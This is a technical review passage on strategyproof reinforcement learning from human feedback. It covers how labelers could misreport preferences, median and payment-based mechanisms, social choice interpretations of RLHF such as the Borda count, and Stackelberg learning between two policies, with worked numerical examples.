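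The data here must be informative about every policy the system might choose, whereas ordinary offline learning needs data that are informative only about the best policy. This is because strategyproofness has to hold whatever the other labelers report, and their reports could lead the system to almost any policy. If the data contain little information about the resulting policy, the system may misjudge how much an honest labeler values it, and labelers may then gain by lying.

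For example, if a labeler's pairs of answers typically differ by 1 in length but by only 0.1 in how well they cite sources, κ_i is about ten times as large as it would be if both differed by 1, and the labeler would need about 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Labelers cannot change κ_i, because it depends on the pairs they see and not on how they answer. The designer can lower it by choosing more varied pairs. If the designer only wants honesty to be an approximate equilibrium, the data need to cover only the policy that results when everyone is honest.

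The second guarantee limits how far social welfare falls below the optimum. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss is at most √(d/k) + k√(d/n) multiplied by a coverage term, which this time involves only the best policy. The first part comes from using the median instead of the mean, and the second from errors in estimating the weights. The preprint argues that the same limit holds if labelers exaggerate in the way just described, because a labeler with a real preference gains nothing by reversing its sign.

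Because of the factor of k in the second part, going from 10 labelers to 100 would require 100 times as many comparisons from each labeler to keep this part the same, or 1,000 times as many in total. The factor may be an artefact of the proof, which changes the labelers' weights one at a time and adds up the effects. It is unnecessary when there is only one feature, because the median then can't move by more than the largest error in any one labeler's weight.

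Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the results from single answers to Markov decision processes, in which the system takes several steps and labelers compare whole sequences. The bounds have the same form, but the preprint's constants grow exponentially with the number of steps. If rewards and features are scaled so that the relevant factor is about 5 for one step, it is about 22,000 for ten steps.

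### Does the median reach the best policy?

According to the final abstract, the algorithm "converges to the optimal policy as the number of labelers and samples increases", given appropriate coverage. The first part of the welfare bound, √(d/k), shrinks as labelers are added. But convergence also requires the median of the labelers' weights to approach their mean, which does not happen in every population.

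Suppose 40% of labelers give a feature a weight of +1 and 60% give it −0.1. The mean weight is 0.34, so the best policy sets the feature to 1. The median stays at −0.1 however many labelers join, so with enough data the algorithm sets the feature to −1. Social welfare is then −0.34 instead of 0.34, a loss of 0.68 that does not shrink with more labelers or data. This calculation is not in the paper, but the example satisfies the preprint's stated assumptions.

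The preprint assumes that the labelers' weights are independent draws from one sub-Gaussian distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. Any distribution with a limited range qualifies, including the one in this example. The proof then assumes that the chance of a labeler's weight lying some distance to one side of the mean is well below one half. There, 60% of labelers have weights 0.44 below the mean, so the step fails. Also assuming that weights are spread symmetrically around their mean would repair the step, because the population's mean and median would then be equal. The only condition given in the final abstract is coverage.

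Averaging would not necessarily do better than the median if all labelers are strategic. If reports must be between −1 and 1, both groups do best by exaggerating to the limit. The mean is then −0.2, and the system again opposes the feature. The median leads to the same decision in this case, without labelers needing to lie.

A different strategyproof rule might still do better than the median. In *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, each person supplies a number and wants the estimate of the population's mean to be close to their own. People can manipulate the sample mean by misreporting. The sample median prevents this, but other truthful estimators are more accurate. In the 40/60 example, a rule that favours the feature unless more than 70% of labelers oppose it would make the right choice and still give nobody a reason to lie. But it would make the wrong choice if the 40% held +0.1 and the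 60% held −1, so the designer needs to know something about the population before choosing the threshold.

Labelers can misstate how much they care. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) instead considers labelers who, when honest, always choose the answer they prefer. They can lie about which answer that is, but not about how strongly they prefer it. In this limit, ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote. Labelers whose choices are partly random can also manipulate their choice probabilities, which is the kind of lie Kleine Buening and colleagues study. But if labelers are honest, the system can infer from these probabilities that the 40% care ten times as much as the 60%.

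### Open problems in the paper

Kleine Buening and colleagues name three directions for further work: rewards that are not linear in known features, restricted sets of policies, and other models of how people make comparisons. All three matter for language models. The designers of these models do not usually have a list of features that explains what people like. The honesty guarantee also requires that a policy can set every feature independently, which a neural network with limited capacity may be unable to do.

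The preprint contains no experiments, and the final abstract mentions none. The bounds have unspecified constants, so they show how the gain from lying shrinks with more data but not how many comparisons a developer would need.

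## How the work relates to pluralistic alignment and social choice

Kleine Buening and colleagues present their RLHF paper as a contribution to pluralistic alignment, which means aligning AI systems with people whose values and preferences differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective when a user wants it. A distributional model gives each answer about as often as the population would. If 60% of a city's residents want to cap rents, a distributional model would favour the cap in about 60% of its answers.

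The strategyproof RLHF paper seeks a single policy with the highest average utility rather than any of these goals. Its median algorithm in effect takes a majority vote on each feature, so a 60% majority always prevails. Standard RLHF can be just as one-sided. In an example from *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, the population is made up of groups of nearly equal size, each with its own favourite answer and no preference among the others. If one group is even slightly larger than each of the others, RLHF always gives that group's favourite.

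*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two questions: what a model should do with disagreement, and whose judgments define success. Mechanism design helps a designer get honest reports once the designer has settled both questions, but it does not settle them.

### The case for social choice theory

Social choice theory is the study of rules, such as voting rules, that combine many people's preferences into one decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers already apply such a rule when they pool labelers' comparisons, but without choosing it deliberately. One of their proposals is to have several labelers rank the same answers and combine the rankings with an explicit voting rule before training the reward model.

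Social choice theorists judge rules by axioms, requirements that a reasonable rule should meet. Pareto optimality, for example, requires a rule to rank one answer above another if everyone prefers the first. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that the standard way of learning rewards fails basic axioms when rewards have to be linear in known features, an assumption Kleine Buening and colleagues also make. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) introduces an algorithm that violates Pareto optimality and a majority axiom less often than the standard method.

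Conitzer and colleagues also discuss strategic voting. In their example, three labelers rate an answer from 0 to 10. Two think it deserves a 6 and the third thinks it deserves a 3, so the average is 5. By reporting 0, the third labeler can lower the average to 4, closer to their own view. The median is 6 either way. Labelers may have less reason to manipulate if they don't know the rule or the other ratings, but Conitzer and colleagues compare relying on that ignorance to relying on obscurity for computer security.

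Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on the same property of the median, but their labelers care about the finished policy rather than the rating of one answer.

### RLHF as a Borda count

Standard RLHF fits one reward function to everyone's comparisons without accounting for who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that these rewards rank answers by Borda count, which here means how often labelers prefer an answer to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward function that can give each answer any value.

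The training procedure raises an answer's reward if it wins more comparisons than the current rewards predict, and lowers it if it wins fewer. The rewards stop changing when each answer's predicted share of wins matches its actual share. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted share, the rewards rank the answers by how often they win. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked long before RLHF.

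Suppose seven labelers compare a short summary, A, with three versions of a long one, B, C and D. Five labelers prefer the short summary to any long one, and two prefer any long one to the short one. All seven think B is the best long version and D the worst. Each labeler judges all six pairs. (This example is not in the paper.)

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won if everyone is honest | 15 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
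| Comparisons won if one labeler lies | 15 | 14 | 10 | 3 |

If everyone is honest, B gets the highest reward, although five of the seven labelers prefer A. One of those five can change the result by lying only about answers they don't want. If they claim that B is the worst of the long versions, B loses two comparisons and A gets the highest reward.

The example also shows that near-duplicates can change the winner under the Borda count. With only A and B, A would win five to two, but adding two weaker versions of B made B the winner. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for language models, which produce many variants of the same answer. Whoever generates the candidate answers can therefore change the result even if every labeler is honest.

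Many developers first reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote rather than using the Borda count. According to Halpern and colleagues, RLHF then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins all three of its contests whether or not the labeler lies. Labelers can still manipulate this rule in other cases, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it too.

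Siththaranjan and colleagues' finding seems to conflict with the earlier result from *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that RLHF becomes strategyproof when labelers' choices contain no randomness, but the two papers make different assumptions about what happens after training. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a system that looks for the answer with the highest reward. In the other paper, the model chooses between two answers with a probability that depends on their rewards. Falsely ranking B below D then only makes the model choose D over B more often, which the labeler does not want. Chatbot training is closer to the first case because it pushes the model towards high-reward answers, though developers usually limit how far the model can move from the original.

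Labelers would also have to work out which false reports would benefit them. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) cites a study by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who used more than 100,000 neural networks to test how easily voters with limited information can learn to manipulate elections. The Borda count was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate, while instant runoff, which eliminates the weakest candidates one by one, was comparatively hard. These elections had at most 21 voters and six candidates, far fewer than the comparisons and possible answers in RLHF.

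### Four responses to unreliable feedback

Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with unreliable feedback, and each depends on different assumptions.

| Response | What it assumes about the people giving feedback | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | They care about both the model and money | A way to charge them, and extra computation |
| Reweighting over time | They want as much influence as possible | A later outcome that shows who was right |
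| Robust estimation | Only a limited fraction of the data is bad | A limit on that fraction |
| Median without payments | They want a particular policy | Features it can set independently, and enough data from each labeler |

Sun, Chen and colleagues study a company that trains one model for several groups of customers, such as hospitals with different specialities (*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, 2024). They show that if the company maximises total welfare without charging anyone, in most circumstances groups can gain by misreporting. Their solution adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each group for the loss its participation causes the others.

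Suppose six doctors at one hospital want short answers, four at another want detailed ones, and each doctor gains 1 from getting the answers they want. The company trains the model to give short answers, and the first hospital pays 4. If the second hospital claims to have seven doctors, it gets detailed answers but pays 6 for a benefit of 4.

Sun and colleagues tested the payments on models based on Llama 2 7B, with two simulated groups that wanted different things, such as harmlessness and humour. Groups that exaggerated their size or their preferences got a model they liked better, but the payments cancelled the gain, so honesty was best in every case. Calculating the payments exactly takes an extra training run for each group, though Sun and colleagues suggest approximations that need less computation. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) applies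 auction-style payments to advertisers. Charging makes sense for customers and advertisers, but it would be odd to charge labelers whom the company is paying. Kleine Buening and colleagues call payments "often impractical".

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, instead let labelers gain or lose influence over many rounds. Each labeler reports the probability that one answer is better than another. The system later observes which answer users preferred and reduces each labeler's weight in proportion to their squared error. A labeler who believes the probability is 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.30 if they exaggerate to 100%. A labeler who wants as much weight as possible therefore does best by reporting honestly. But someone who wants the model to oppose rent control might exaggerate anyway, accepting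 a lower weight later to push the model in that direction now.

Reweighting also needs something to check the reports against. Hao and Duan's extended version, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), uses questions such as whether a road is congested, which road-sensor data can settle afterwards. Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing offers no such check. They also criticise the median because it gives no extra weight to the most accurate person, even when everyone is honest. This is a weakness when a question has a right answer, but it matters less when people disagree about values.

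*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) makes no assumption about what labelers want. It allows a fixed fraction of the comparisons to be corrupted by attack or noise, and chooses a policy that does well under the least favourable rewards consistent with the data. This can protect against malicious labelers, but the protection weakens as the corrupt fraction grows, and the method gives strategic labelers no reason to keep that fraction small.

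Labelers may be careless as well as dishonest. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model both effort and truthfulness. They propose a method called Acyclic Peer Agreement and define three properties it should have, which they still hope to prove. Rewarding labelers for agreeing with each other has a familiar weakness, since they can agree perfectly without reading anything if they all choose the left-hand answer.

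### How costly is strategyproofness in practice?

The 1/k limit on the welfare that strategyproof methods can achieve describes only the worst case. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* examines how much welfare strategyproof methods lose on real data. It leaves aside learning preferences from noisy comparisons and analyzes which rules for combining known preferences are strategyproof.

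Their main example is random dictatorship, which settles each question the way a randomly drawn labeler would. They prove that a single model can match its average effect on everyone's welfare, or come as close as desired, so the developer does not need a separate model for each labeler. The result resembles distributional pluralism, since each view prevails about as often as people hold it.

In theory, random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare, which is worse than 1/k. The paper measures welfare relative to choosing at random, so a person's welfare can be negative and cancel other people's gains. The worst case arises when a few people care strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite.

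The authors then tested the rule on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In all four datasets, it lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on what was better and differed in how much they cared. The chatbot data, from 2,387 labelers, contained more conflict, and some labelers ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random. This also happened under standard RLHF and under the policy with the highest average welfare.

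A designer can set a minimum welfare level for everyone, with some loss of average welfare. But the method does this by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum, so labelers may have a reason to exaggerate how badly a policy would affect them.

These results suggest that the worst cases may be uncommon, at least when a small set of features captures people's preferences. They do not test the median algorithm or show how people would answer if they knew the rule.

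### Do real labelers act strategically?

An obvious objection to this work is that labelers may rarely lie to influence a model. Companies often pay them and give them guidelines to follow. A labeler who supplies a tiny share of the data and does not know how the company will combine it has little to gain from lying, and could lose the job. The papers above use proofs and simulations to show that labelers can benefit from misreporting, but none documents labelers doing it to steer a language model.

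The closest evidence comes from studies, cited by Hao and Duan, of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. To get better-paid work, many workers falsely claimed to have the required experience, background or devices. This shows that workers respond to financial incentives, but not that they care what a model learns from their answers.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, arguing that labelers' answers to complex questions about values often reflect no genuine preference. People without a preference have nothing to misreport, and a strategyproof method would not make their answers more meaningful. The designer would first need to find out which answers express a stable view.

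There is more reason to worry about strategic behaviour when developers collect feedback from the public or from organisations with a stake in the result. A tenants' association helping to train a city's chatbot cares what the chatbot says about rent control, and no employer supervises the association's feedback. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that earlier work on incentives typically assumes contracted, professional labellers. It proposes showing ordinary users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and using their choices to judge how reliable each user is. This could identify careless users, but it could miss a campaigner who chooses carefully on most topics and lies only about rent control.

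Open participation also lets a labeler shift the median by opening several accounts. Conitzer and colleagues discuss false-name-proofness, which means that nobody can gain by doing this. In the earlier example of a chatbot that urges people with back pain to see a doctor, three labelers had weights of 0.9, −0.1 and −0.2, and the median was −0.1. If the first labeler opens two more accounts and answers honestly on all three, the median becomes 0.9. A developer who invites public feedback would therefore need to verify identities as well as use a strategyproof rule.

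### A game between two policies

Kleine Buening's later work on preference learning still uses game theory, but the players are policies rather than the people who supply the data. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) train two policies that play against each other. The Leader answers a prompt. The Follower sees the prompt and the Leader's answer and is trained to write an answer that people would prefer. The Leader learns to give answers that are hard to improve on. The method treats labelers' comparisons as truthful, so it does not protect against misreporting.

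It is designed for preferences that no single reward function can represent. Suppose 40% of labelers rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Different majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward function cannot reproduce this cycle, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The answer RLHF favours can then depend on which pairs are in the data.

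Nash learning from human feedback, an existing alternative, looks for an equilibrium between two policies that choose at the same time. Here it would choose A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. In the Stackelberg version, the Leader always chooses A, because the best reply to A, which is C, wins only 60% of the time, compared with 65% for the best reply to B and 75% for the best reply to C.

The Follower can also help a user who rejects the first answer. If the three groups are equally large and a user wants A, three random draws include A about 70% of the time. If the Follower responds to each rejected answer with the one that beats it, the user always sees all three answers within three tries.

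One language model can play both roles. It acts as the Follower when the prompt asks it to improve the previous answer. Pásztor and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, using preferences estimated from 11,826 human-annotated dialogues. The Leader's answers beat the original model's in 73% of comparisons and a standard RLHF method's in 61%, and tied with a Nash method's. The Follower's answers beat those of the same three models in 80%, 66% and 59% of comparisons, and beat the Leader's in 60.5%. A preference model, not people, judged these comparisons.

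They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3. The table compares it with a version trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 to judge answers, and the scores here are corrected for length. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | IFEval accuracy |
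|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 67.5% |
| DPO version | 33.4% | 75.2% |
| Stackelberg Leader | 35.0% | 71.7% |
| Stackelberg Follower | 44.6% | 61.9% |

The Follower had the highest win rate of the four but was the worst at following instructions. The starting model's accuracy also fell, to 59.9%, when it had to improve an earlier answer. Pásztor and colleagues suggest the longer prompt may be the cause.

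*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) studies training on users' follow-up messages, a step further from relying on contracted labelers. These users could act strategically too. For example, a user who wants a chatbot to oppose rent control could object to every balanced answer on the subject, and the developer would have no simple way to tell this from honest dissatisfaction.
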